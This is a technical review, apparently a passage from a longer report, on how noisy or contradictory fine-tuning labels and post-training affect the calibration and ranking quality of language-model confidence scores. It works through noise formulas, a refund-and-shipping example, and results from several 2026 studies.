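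The slope reaches zero at $r = (K-1)/K$, which is 75% for four options and 50% for two. At that point the labels contain no information, and at higher noise rates the order reverses. Some papers define noise as replacement by any option, including the original one. By that definition, the 40% noise in this example would be 53%.

The result holds for the probability of the top answer, but not for every confidence signal. Take one question whose clean labels split evenly between two of the four options, and another with 0.8 on one option and the rest spread evenly over the other three. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.72, so the first question looks slightly more certain. After 40% noise the entropies are 1.27 and 1.24, so the order reverses. Agreement between samples has a different problem, because noise shrinks the gap between questions and a smaller gap is harder to detect with few samples.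 With ten samples per question, the gap between the 0.95 and 0.60 questions is about two standard errors before the noise and 0.7 afterwards.

### Noise confined to some topics

The argument above holds only if $r$ is the same for every question. Suppose 40% of the labels on refund questions are wrong and the labels on shipping questions are clean. The model's confidence in a refund answer falls from 0.95 to 0.577, while its confidence in a shipping answer stays at 0.60. The refund answer is still more likely to be right, but it now has the lower confidence.

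Suppose each topic contains equal numbers of easy questions (0.95) and hard ones (0.60). With clean labels, a system that keeps half its answers keeps all the easy ones, and its selective accuracy is 95%. With noise in the refund topic, it keeps every shipping answer and no refund answers, so its selective accuracy is 77.5%. Accuracy on all the questions is also 77.5%, so the selective gain is zero. AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.63. The noise doesn't change the most probable answer to any question, so overall accuracy stays the same and the whole loss is in the ranking term of the selective-classification gap. If both topics had 40% noise, there would be twice as many wrong labels, but AUROC would stay at 0.75.

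Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, work out the general theory for two options. If each question has its own flip rate $f$, below one half and the same for both labels, the formula becomes

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The sign never changes, so the better option still gets the higher probability, and the ideal model is as accurate as one trained on clean labels. But thresholds other than one half shift with the flip rate. A clean threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.56 where the flip rate is 40% and stays at 0.8 where it is zero, so a developer would need to know each topic's flip rate to set the threshold correctly. The order of examples by confidence can also change, because the flip rate need not be related to $p$.

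Menon and colleagues also identify a form of uneven noise that does no harm, in which flips are most common on questions where $p$ is closest to one half. The formula shows why confidence stays informative in this case, since both factors on the right grow in size as $p$ moves away from one half. If an easy question at 0.95 has a flip rate of 5% and a hard one at 0.60 has a flip rate of 40%, they end up at 0.905 and 0.52, so the gap between them grows from 0.35 to 0.385. They find this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder items. It seems a worse model of company records, where labels can conflict on an easy question because, for example, a retailer changed its return window.

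Much of this theory is about ranking questions by the probability of one particular label, rather than ranking answers by confidence. Suppose "yes" labels turn into "no" 40% of the time and "no" labels never change. A question with a 0.95 probability of "yes" falls to 0.57, while a question with a 0.60 probability of "no" rises to 0.76. The questions are still in the right order by their probability of "yes", as a standard theorem implies, but their order by confidence has reversed.

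With more than two options, a matrix describes label noise in general, and its entries give the probability that each true label turns into each observed one. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) write the noisy probabilities as this matrix times the clean ones. Uniform noise is the special case where all off-diagonal entries are equal. If annotators often write B for A but never confuse C with anything, the model loses confidence on questions whose answer is A but not on those whose answer is C.

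Uneven label noise is common, and its types have standard names. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uniform noise from noise that varies by class, group or individual case. Its example of group-level noise is medical diagnosis, where labelling errors can be more frequent for some groups of patients than for others.

### Finite data

The ideal model uses the exact label frequencies, but a real training set gives only a sample of the labels. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) points out that expressing a probability of 0.75 takes four ordinary labels, three of one kind and one of the other. If a question has only one label, each answer's observed frequency is either one or zero.

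Noise makes this worse by narrowing the gaps between questions. Ranking the 0.95 question above the 0.60 question 95% of the time, from observed label frequencies alone, takes roughly six or seven labels for each. Uniform noise of 40% doesn't change the true order, but it raises the number of labels needed to about fifty for each question, roughly eight times as many.

A model pools information across similar prompts rather than counting labels separately for each question. This helps, but theory suggests it may not help much. De Juan and colleagues cite a result that the best possible error in estimating label probabilities at a point shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ a measure of how smoothly the probabilities vary. With $\alpha = 1$ and only ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 4,000 times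 as much data. Language presumably has far more structure than this worst case assumes, so the figure doesn't predict how much data fine-tuning needs.

Experiments that fine-tune models to match label frequencies have had mixed results. *Learning to vary* (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce the variety of next words that people choose, using between 1 and 32 labels per prompt. Sixteen labels did nearly as well as 32, though few companies have even sixteen for each prompt and many have one. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), Baldelli and colleagues used sixteen fresh draws per prompt in each of two passes through the data, but the match remained poor. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the average distance from the target after fine-tuning was 0.60 on training prompts and 0.67 on new ones, improvements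 of 0.14 and 0.07.

### Memorised labels

When every prompt appears only once, matching the label frequencies no longer gives the lowest training loss. For example, if each question has four options and its clean labels would be unanimous, but 40% of labels are replaced by a wrong option chosen uniformly at random, a model that assigns probability 0.6 to the right answer and 0.133 to each wrong one has an average loss of 1.11. A model large enough to memorise every example can bring its training loss close to zero by assigning each observed label a probability near one, even when the label is wrong. Its confidence on the training questions is then uniformly high and doesn't distinguish the false labels from the true ones.

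The effect of memorisation on confidence in answers to new questions is less clear. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorised wrong labels in four-digit addition and in two-step reasoning about relations. The models still computed the correct intermediate results even when they gave a memorised wrong answer, and the memorisation often did little harm to their reasoning elsewhere. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) likewise found that models trained on an arithmetic task with about 80% of the labels wrong could still recover the true rule internally, although having to fit the noisy labels suppressed it. If this carries over to fine-tuned models, a linear probe might still separate right answers from wrong ones when the token probabilities no longer do.

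Findings also conflict on when networks memorise wrong labels. *Shape of Thought* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that networks learn consistent patterns first and fit noise later, which would make short fine-tuning fairly safe. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that models often memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones very early in training.

Memorisation can leave accuracy intact, so an accuracy test may miss it. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage of fine-tuning in which test accuracy is still good but test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is high. Long training and large learning rates made the problem worse. High perplexity shows that the probabilities have become poor, but not whether their order has worsened or only their level.

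### Scattered errors and a single false rule

The wrong labels discussed so far mostly disagree with each other. When they all support one coherent falsehood, matching label frequencies can mislead the user, because an ideal model gives the false answer a probability of one if the data contains no correct labels.

When a question has four options and the clean labels all agree, errors scattered evenly across the wrong options give each one a probability of $r/3$, where $r$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That probability never exceeds 1/3, even if every label is wrong. The right answer stays the most probable until three quarters of the labels are wrong, or until half are wrong if the errors all follow a single false rule.

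In the refund and shipping example, the shipping labels are all correct, but a share of the refund labels is false. The false labels are either scattered at random or follow one rule that always picks the same wrong option for a given question. With no false labels, accuracy is 77.5%, selective accuracy at 50% coverage is 95% and AUROC is 0.75.

| False refund labels | Kind of error | Accuracy | Selective accuracy at 50% coverage | AUROC |
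|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Scattered | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.63 |
| 40% | One rule | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.63 |
| 60% | Scattered | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.63 |
| 60% | One rule | 42.5% | 77.5% | 0.89 |
| 80% | Scattered | 42.5% | 77.5% | 0.89 |
| 80% | One rule | 42.5% | 48.3% | 0.74 |
| 100% | Scattered | 42.5% | 77.5% | 0.89 |
| 100% | One rule | 42.5% | 48.3% | 0.56 |

In the last two rows, the model saw the same number of false labels and is equally inaccurate. Its wrong refund answers have low confidence after training on scattered errors, so a reviewer would catch them, but after training on one rule they have the same confidence as its correct shipping answers.

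The derivation suggests that scattered contradictions should harm the informativeness of confidence less than consistent error does, though none of these works proves it. The table shows that this should hold only when few correct labels compete with the false rule. With 40% false labels, the top probability does not distinguish the two kinds of error. With 60%, the single false rule produces the better AUROC, because competition between the false and true answers lowers confidence on exactly the questions the model now gets wrong. Its accuracy is much worse, but AUROC does not measure that. A fair test therefore has to report the share of false labels and the accuracy alongside AUROC.

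If each training question has one label, rule-governed and arbitrary errors differ mainly in their effect on new questions. A model can memorise either kind of false answer equally easily, but only a rule lets it work out answers to questions it hasn't seen. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that isolates this difference. The toolkit fine-tunes small language models on sums of two single-digit numbers with a constant added to every answer, and compares them with controls trained on answers that are off by a random amount. It holds out 24 of the 81 possible sums from training and measures the probability of every candidate answer. The manual reports no results; experiments with contradictory or noisy labels on other tasks come closer to a test.

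### Pretrained knowledge and short training

The ideal model starts with no bias toward any answer, whereas a pretrained model may already give the right answer a probability of 0.95. Under cross-entropy, each label changes an option's score in proportion to the difference between the option's current probability and its target, which is 1 for the labeled option and 0 for the others. At 0.95, a correct label therefore raises the right answer's score in proportion to 0.05 and a false label lowers it in proportion to 0.95, so one false label has as much effect as nineteen correct ones. If 40% of the labels are false, training lowers the probability on average until it reaches 0.6.

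Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes, so the model's confidence may end up anywhere between 0.95 and 0.6. If confidence moved the same fraction of the way on every question, the questions would keep their ranking. But the fractions may differ, because all the questions share the same weights and some answers are easier to change than others. Prior knowledge could also help preserve the ranking by keeping confidence high on well-known facts, regardless of the new labels. It helps less with a company's own rules, which the model never saw in pretraining.

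The mathematical guarantee of calibration is narrower than people often assume. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) notes that the predictor minimising a proper loss is calibrated when the search covers all possible predictors. It describes the same claim for a restricted family of predictors as folklore, and any actual network can represent only a restricted family. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) adds that cross-entropy falls far short of its guarantee when there is little data.

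The derivation covers only the probability the model assigns to its answer, not P(True) or stated confidence. A model could match the 70/30 split in its training labels exactly and still write that it is 95% sure.

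## Confidence before and after ordinary fine-tuning

Testing these predictions would mean fine-tuning a model on conflicting labels and checking whether its confidence ranks answers less well afterwards. However, fine-tuning changes confidence even without deliberate conflicts in the data. Five studies from 2026 compare models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on material such as translations, maths problems and chat transcripts. These datasets may contain accidental contradictions, but they were not designed to be inconsistent.

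### Translation, reading questions and maths problems

*Confident in a Confidence Score* has the most evidence on ranking. It covers six models: the small, older BART Base and Flan-T5 Base, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

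They computed twelve confidence metrics for each model and task. Six use the model's probabilities, including average token log-probability, average token entropy and three scores from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable candidate answers. Three measure how much the output varies when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. The last three multiply a probability score by a consistency score. They measured how well each metric ranked the answers with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

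The researchers tested 216 configurations, combining six models, three tasks and twelve metrics. They found that fine-tuning worsened the PRR in 112 configurations (43 significantly) and improved it in 104 (47 significantly). They conclude that fine-tuning changes the ranking substantially and that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the original model.

These totals probably overstate how unpredictable the effect is. Some metrics, such as token probability, rise with confidence, and others, such as entropy, fall with it. According to an appendix, paired metrics have mirror-image PRR values for this reason. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.626 and that of average token entropy fell by 0.638. Both changes reflect the same improvement, because a useful entropy score should be low when the answer is good. Yet the totals appear to count the first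 as an improvement and the second as a deterioration. If so, a mix of metrics with opposite signs would split roughly evenly between improvements and deteriorations whatever fine-tuning did.

Average token probability avoids this problem, since a higher value always means more confidence. Its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and fell in the other five. It rose for all six models on SQuAD and for five of them on translation. On the maths problems, it fell by between 0.26 and 0.47 for the four smaller models and rose for the two largest. Most of the other metrics show a similar pattern once their signs are aligned.

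Some of the improvement may only reflect the model learning what the task is. The researchers note that a pretrained model often continues the text instead of answering, so its confidence before fine-tuning may not mean much. They therefore compared the model after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the final model. The PRR was lower at the end in 110 of the 216 configurations, but only two of those declines were significant. For average token probability, the PRR rose in 15 of 18 combinations. The other three fell, all on SQuAD, and two of those declines were smaller than 0.01.

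In these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning more often improved than damaged the ranking based on the simplest confidence signal. The exceptions are large enough to matter, especially in maths.

### Why the order changes

To find the cause of the damage, the researchers followed individual test questions from the first epoch to the end of training. They call a change "relatively overconfident" if confidence rose while quality fell, and "relatively underconfident" if the reverse happened. When they measured confidence by average token probability, overconfident changes outnumbered underconfident ones in 13 of the 18 combinations. The most extreme of these was Llama on SQuAD, where 51% of changes were overconfident and 12% underconfident. But for Flan-T5 on translation, 80% of changes were underconfident.

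*Confident in a Confidence Score* attributes this to a general rise in probability. From one epoch to the next, confidence rose for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task, and often the answer had not improved. But a general rise can make the ranking worse only if some scores rise more than others for reasons unrelated to quality.

The researchers therefore looked at pairs of test questions where the better output started with the higher confidence. The confidence order no longer matches the quality order if only one of them flips. For BART on SQuAD, only the confidence order flipped in 14% of pairs per epoch, and only the quality order flipped in 6%. Confidence-only flips were more common in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and task. For the two largest models, however, quality-only flips were more common on every task, so the explanation fits the smaller models better.

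Within the first kind, confidence often changed even though the output's quality did not. This accounted for up to 99.9% of cases for BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and the maths problems.

Resemblance to the training data might change a model's confidence in an output without changing the output's quality. Fine-tuning concentrates probability on the target answers, and outputs similar to those answers may gain probability too. If a retailer fine-tunes a model on its refund emails, for example, a wrong answer phrased like a standard refund email could get a higher score than a right answer in unfamiliar wording. To test this, the researchers measured each test example's similarity to its nearest training example. On some datasets, including SQuAD and the maths problems, they found small but statistically significant positive correlations between similarity and confidence. These support the explanation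 but leave most of the reordering unexplained, and the experiment did not vary similarity while holding everything else fixed.

The study also reports that consistency-based scores tend towards underconfidence after fine-tuning. It bases this on the variation between dropout samples, another metric that falls as confidence rises. If the researchers used the raw variation as the confidence score, they would count an answer as underconfident when it improved and its samples agreed more, even though both changes are desirable.

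As a practical test, they fine-tuned the six models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, after removing the subjective and unanswerable ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. In one example, before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

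Across six models and twelve metrics, AUROC for detecting right answers fell in 35 of 72 cases. The sign problem also affects this count, but the split stays close to half when the metrics are aligned. For average token probability, AUROC rose in four models and fell in two, with the larger fall in Qwen, from 0.687 to 0.553. The test questions are part of a filtered set of at most 817, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise.

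### High-confidence errors after post-training

Companies often start from a model that its developer has already fine-tuned to follow instructions. This post-training usually begins with SFT on example conversations. Many developers then add reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the length-normalised probability of the answer and counted wrong answers that scored at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each, and the post-trained versions between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed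 that 98.6% were false, so mistakes in the answer key don't explain the increase.

Because the threshold stayed fixed, part of the increase could come from a general rise in the scores. For Mistral-7B, the share of questions scoring at least 0.95 rose from 11% before post-training to 25% after. Among right answers, the share rose from 20% to 45%, and among wrong answers it rose from 0.9% to 10.5%. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots these last two shares against each other at every threshold, and a single curve could pass through both the before and after points. The figures could therefore result from scores that rose without changing order, or from scores that became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

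Either way, if a company kept the old threshold, more of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Among Mistral-7B answers with confidence of at least 0.95, accuracy fell from 96% to 75% after post-training. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. When Huang and colleagues withheld the least confident 20% of the post-trained model's answers above 0.95, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7%. Withholding 30% brought it to 79.1%. For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the same two cuts raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3% and 82.0%.

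These figures allow a rough comparison at equal coverage. The 79.1% applies to about 3,900 Mistral-7B answers. The base model had about 2,500 answers above 0.95, of which 96% were right. For its top 3,900 to be only 79.1% right, the next 1,400 would have to be right just 49% of the time, barely above the average for all its answers below 0.95. So selective accuracy at that coverage very probably fell. Overall accuracy also fell, from 52.3% to 41.6%, which alone could explain the drop in selective accuracy.

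The accuracy figures are unreliable. In the same study's breakdown by dataset, Mistral-7B's accuracy rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The counts of high-confidence errors also differ between tables, though they always rise for the released instruction-tuned models.

The most direct evidence on ranking is that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. A possible reason is that the post-trained models repeated their mistakes when resampled, giving the same wrong answer again in 68.4% of their high-confidence errors. But the 0.51 may describe only answers that scored above 0.95. On that subset, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen, while the answer's own probability had 0.661 and 0.723. If the base figure covers all answers and the instruction-tuned figure covers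 only this subset, part of the drop comes from comparing an easier set of answers with a harder one.

Another of their experiments suggests that the information can remain in the model after fine-tuning. Linear probes fitted to Mistral-7B's activations near the output separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. After ten epochs of DPO, newly fitted probes reached 0.80.

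### How much comes from supervised fine-tuning

Post-training combines several methods, so the totals for released models don't isolate the effect of SFT. Huang and colleagues separated the stages using a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published every intermediate model. High-confidence errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. SFT accounts for about a quarter of the total increase. Answers averaged around three tokens at every stage, so differences in length are unlikely to explain much of the increase.

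The count of high-confidence errors can be misleading when answer length changes, as it did in a second series based on Mistral-7B. SFT cut these errors from 186 to 13, but the SFT model wrote full sentences averaging about eleven tokens, while the base model's answers averaged about three. Ordinary words such as "the" or "official" have plausible alternatives, so they lower a sentence's average token probability even when the model puts nearly all its probability on one name. At the first token, entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98, which suggests that the model's distribution had become more concentrated. At a lower threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model.

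The prompt format also affects the number of high-confidence errors. Developers usually put a question to an instruction-tuned model in a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's message and the model's reply. Removing the template reduced the tuned Mistral-7B's high-confidence errors from 1,630 to 864, while the base model made 63. For Llama 3 8B, they fell from 637 to 108, while the base model made 18. Huang and colleagues conclude that changed weights explain most of the increase over the base models. But without the template, only about half of that increase remains for Mistral-7B, and about 15% for Llama. The comparison is imperfect because the base model's prompt included two worked examples and the tuned model's prompt without the template had none.

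### Calibration with and without the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of a model's weights on its confidence from the effect of the prompt format. They used six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from the probabilities of the answer letters. They tested each base model without a chat template and each tuned model both with and without one.

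Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template. The effect on ECE varied greatly between models. Without the template, tuning raised ECE from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B. In this study, changing the weights affected ECE more than adding the template did, whereas the error counts for Llama 3 8B suggest the opposite. The two studies use different tasks and measures, and a count of errors above 0.95 confidence is much more sensitive than ECE to small changes near that threshold.

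Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed models the same answers, either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own, P(True) was higher by 16 points on average, stated percentages by 18, and confidence expressed in words such as "high" or "very low" by 27. A before-and-after comparison could therefore show a change in confidence only because the answer moved from one part of the prompt to another.

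In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on three tests: MMLU, school science questions and common-sense questions. Instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer probabilities in all nine combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, it rose from 4.4% to 21.3%, while accuracy barely changed. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six combinations and rose in three.

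The fall in ECE doesn't mean that tuning taught the models which answers were wrong. On the science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning. Its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, which is closer to its accuracy, so ECE fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. On MMLU, its stated confidence rose by a similar amount, from 48.2% to 91.8%, but its accuracy was lower, at 64.1% before tuning and 68.4% after. Its confidence was therefore further from its accuracy than before, and ECE rose from 16.6% to 23.7%.

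This also helps to explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made stated confidence less calibrated in every model. They asked each model for its confidence in each of the four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that replied "90%" to every option would have an ECE of 65%. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right, so higher confidence more often improved calibration.

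Neither study measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was worse after fine-tuning. But the Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so inflated confidence could have worsened it even if the ranking stayed the same.

### Whether pretrained confidence survives

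*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way, concluding that much of a model's confidence pattern persists through SFT. Fan and colleagues pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on a public instruction dataset and tested it on 20 benchmarks before and after.

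The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, averaged over a whole benchmark. For each benchmark, they correlated the nine averages before fine-tuning with the nine afterwards. The mean correlation was about 0.67 for the small models and 0.41 for the larger ones. In the small models, the correlation was 0.87 for common-sense questions and 0.82 for science, but only 0.21 for tasks about whether one sentence implies another. In the larger models, it was 0.40 for common-sense questions and 0.49 for science.

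A high correlation here means that models with higher average confidence than others before fine-tuning tend to have higher average confidence afterwards too. Suppose three models start with average confidence of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on a benchmark where each is right about half the time. After fine-tuning, the averages are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The correlation is 1, yet all three models have become badly overconfident. Fine-tuning could also have shuffled the scores among right and wrong answers within each model without changing the correlation, because an average doesn't depend on which answer got which score.

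Fan and colleagues suggest that developers can use confidence during pretraining to predict calibration on common-sense and science questions after SFT. The correlations don't establish this, because they compare confidence at the two stages and leave out accuracy. A separate analysis tests whether a model is more confident on the benchmarks where it is more accurate. Confidence and accuracy agree strongly for science but poorly for common sense, both before and after SFT. This analysis ranks whole benchmarks rather than individual answers.

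Persistence was also lower at 1 billion parameters than at 240 million, and companies mostly fine-tune models larger than either, so the evidence for persistence is weakest at the sizes that matter most. With only nine models, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging over 20 benchmarks reduces the noise, but all 20 results come from the same nine models.

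The five studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things:

| Study | Comparison | Confidence signal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Same model before, during and after SFT | Twelve probability and consistency scores | Ranking (PRR and AUROC) |
| Huang and colleagues | Base and post-trained models, some with intermediate stages | Answer probability, semantic entropy, probes | Mostly errors at a fixed threshold and calibration; some ranking |
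| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned models, with and without chat template | Answer-letter probability, P(True), stated confidence | Calibration (ECE), plus the Brier score |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned models | Answer probability, stated confidence | Calibration (ECE) |
| Fan and colleagues | Nine models at each of two sizes, before and after SFT | Average probability over a benchmark | Persistence of average confidence across models |

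Fine-tuning can simultaneously raise a model's confidence, worsen its calibration, preserve its position relative to other models, and improve the ranking of its answers. The calibration results are the most consistent, at least for token probabilities after instruction tuning. The ranking results are mixed and come mainly from one study.

### Matched controls

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on contradictory records and AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If fine-tuning on clean records would have reduced it to 0.72, the contradictions account for only 0.02 of the fall. A before-and-after comparison can also hide harm. If AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.65 after fine-tuning on contradictory records but would have reached 0.75 with clean ones, the contradictions reduced the gain by 0.10. This second case is realistic, since the ranking by token probability improved after fine-tuning in most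 of the combinations in *Confident in a Confidence Score*.

A matched control is a second copy of the same model, fine-tuned in the same way on data that differ only in their consistency. Both copies have to be trained for the same number of steps, because the PRR can change as training continues. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured the PRR after each of ten epochs and found that it fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The paper also varied the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000, which made a significant difference in 31 of 216 configurations. More examples mean more training steps if the number of epochs is fixed, so the paper repeated the test with 2,500 steps throughout, and the difference was still significant in 13 configurations. A developer who removes the contradictory examples therefore has to replace them with consistent ones for the control to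 be fair.

The replacement answers should have the same length and style as the originals, because longer answers affected the error count for Mistral-7B. They should also contain a similar mix of facts the model could already recall and facts that are new to it, because training on new facts may by itself affect confidence. The test should use the same prompt, chat template and confidence-scoring method for both models.

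For Llama on translation, fine-tuning raised the PRR of average token probability by an average of 0.092 over three runs with different random seeds, but the standard deviation was 0.107, so a single run could easily have shown a fall. With that much variation, a small difference between one model trained on clean data and one trained on contradictory data would mean little.

Pairs of released base and instruction-tuned models can't serve as such a control because their training differs in far more than the consistency of the data. It is easier to start from a clean dataset and corrupt a chosen share of the labels. A run on the uncorrupted labels is then the control, with the same prompts and number of examples.

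## Experiments with contradictory or noisy labels

The most direct experiment would fine-tune one language model on contradictory answers and a matched control on consistent ones, then compare how well each model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A limited search found no study that does this and reports AUROC or selective accuracy. The closest studies either include a clean control but don't measure this separation, or measure it on something other than a language model trained on conflicting answers.

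*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state how sure it was, using agreement between its own samples as the target. On trivia questions held out from training, the stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.774. In a control that shuffled the confidence targets rather than the answers, AUROC was 0.501, no better than chance. But the stated confidence of such small models is already close to chance before training, so the control shows only that shuffled targets prevented an improvement, not that contradictory data can damage a signal that already works.

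### Random errors in a decision model

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran the closest experiment with contradictory answers. They fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters. Its input is a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. It outputs a probability for each option rather than text, and the confidence signal is the probability of the option it selects.

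A larger language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test questions. Khan and Misri replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the training labels with a different option chosen at random and left the test labels unchanged. Every message is different, so the wrong labels contradict the labels on similar messages rather than on identical ones. Four runs on the same examples with clean labels serve as a matched control.

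They also tried paired errors, in which each wrong label is the option that the clean models most often confuse with the right one. A question about logging in, for instance, always gets the label for password problems. Mean confidence in this table is accuracy plus the gap they report:

| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
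| 10% random errors | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% random errors | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% paired errors | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

Label errors turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one, the reverse of the problem in the opening example. With Laya, a fixed threshold would probably send reviewers far more answers than before, many of them correct.

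The drop in confidence is close to what the theory predicts. With three options per question, the formula for uniform noise would reduce the clean model's mean confidence of 93.5% to about 84%, 75% and 57% at the three noise levels. The actual figures are 82%, 71% and 54%. Each noisy result comes from a single run, but an 11-point drop at 10% noise is large compared with the differences between the four clean runs, whose ECE ranged from 6.6% to 7.3%.

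The experiment doesn't show whether the wrong labels lowered confidence by changing what Laya learned or by distorting its calibration. After training, Laya's software adjusts the model's confidence by temperature scaling, using the tenth of the training examples that it set aside. In the noisy runs, those examples had wrong labels too. A model that is right on 86.7% of clean labels agrees with only about 79% of labels when a tenth of them are wrong. Temperature scaling would therefore pull its confidence down towards 79% even if the errors had not affected its weights. At 20% and 40% noise, the same calculation gives about 68% and 51%. Khan and Misri acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. Errors in calibration labels alone can have a large effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of these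 labels cut the share of questions a system answered from 85% to 8.5%.

### Why calibration error looked normal at 10% noise

At 10% noise, ECE was 6.4%, slightly better than the 7.0% with clean labels. A developer who tracked only accuracy and ECE would conclude that the label errors had no effect.

ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is five points overconfident scores the same as one that is five points underconfident. The clean model was 6.6 points overconfident, and the model trained with 10% noise was 4.6 points underconfident. Linear interpolation between these two runs gives a gap of zero at about 6% noise, where the errors would seem to have improved calibration. The paired errors also produced an ECE of 8.9%, close to the clean value, although the model had become clearly underconfident.

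### What the decision model reveals about ranking

Khan and Misri took the questions that the clean model got right, divided them into four groups by that model's confidence, and counted how many in each group each noisy model got wrong. The noisy models first went wrong on the questions where the clean model was least confident. Khan and Misri report neither AUROC nor selective accuracy, and this analysis is the closest they come to either.

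If the noisy models had kept the clean model's ranking, their new errors would fall mostly among low-scoring answers, where a reviewer would find them. But the analysis uses the clean model's confidence, so it would not detect a noisy model that was very sure of its new mistakes.

There are also two reasons to expect some reordering across the whole test set, even with random errors at a uniform rate. First, the effect of noise depends on the number of options, which ranges from three or fewer to twelve. By the noise formula, 40% random errors lower a probability of 0.65 to 0.40 on a twelve-option question and a probability of 0.60 to 0.44 on a three-option question, which reverses their order. Second, the software fits a separate temperature for each type of question, which can move one type's scores past another's.

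### Accuracy falls sooner than the ideal model predicts

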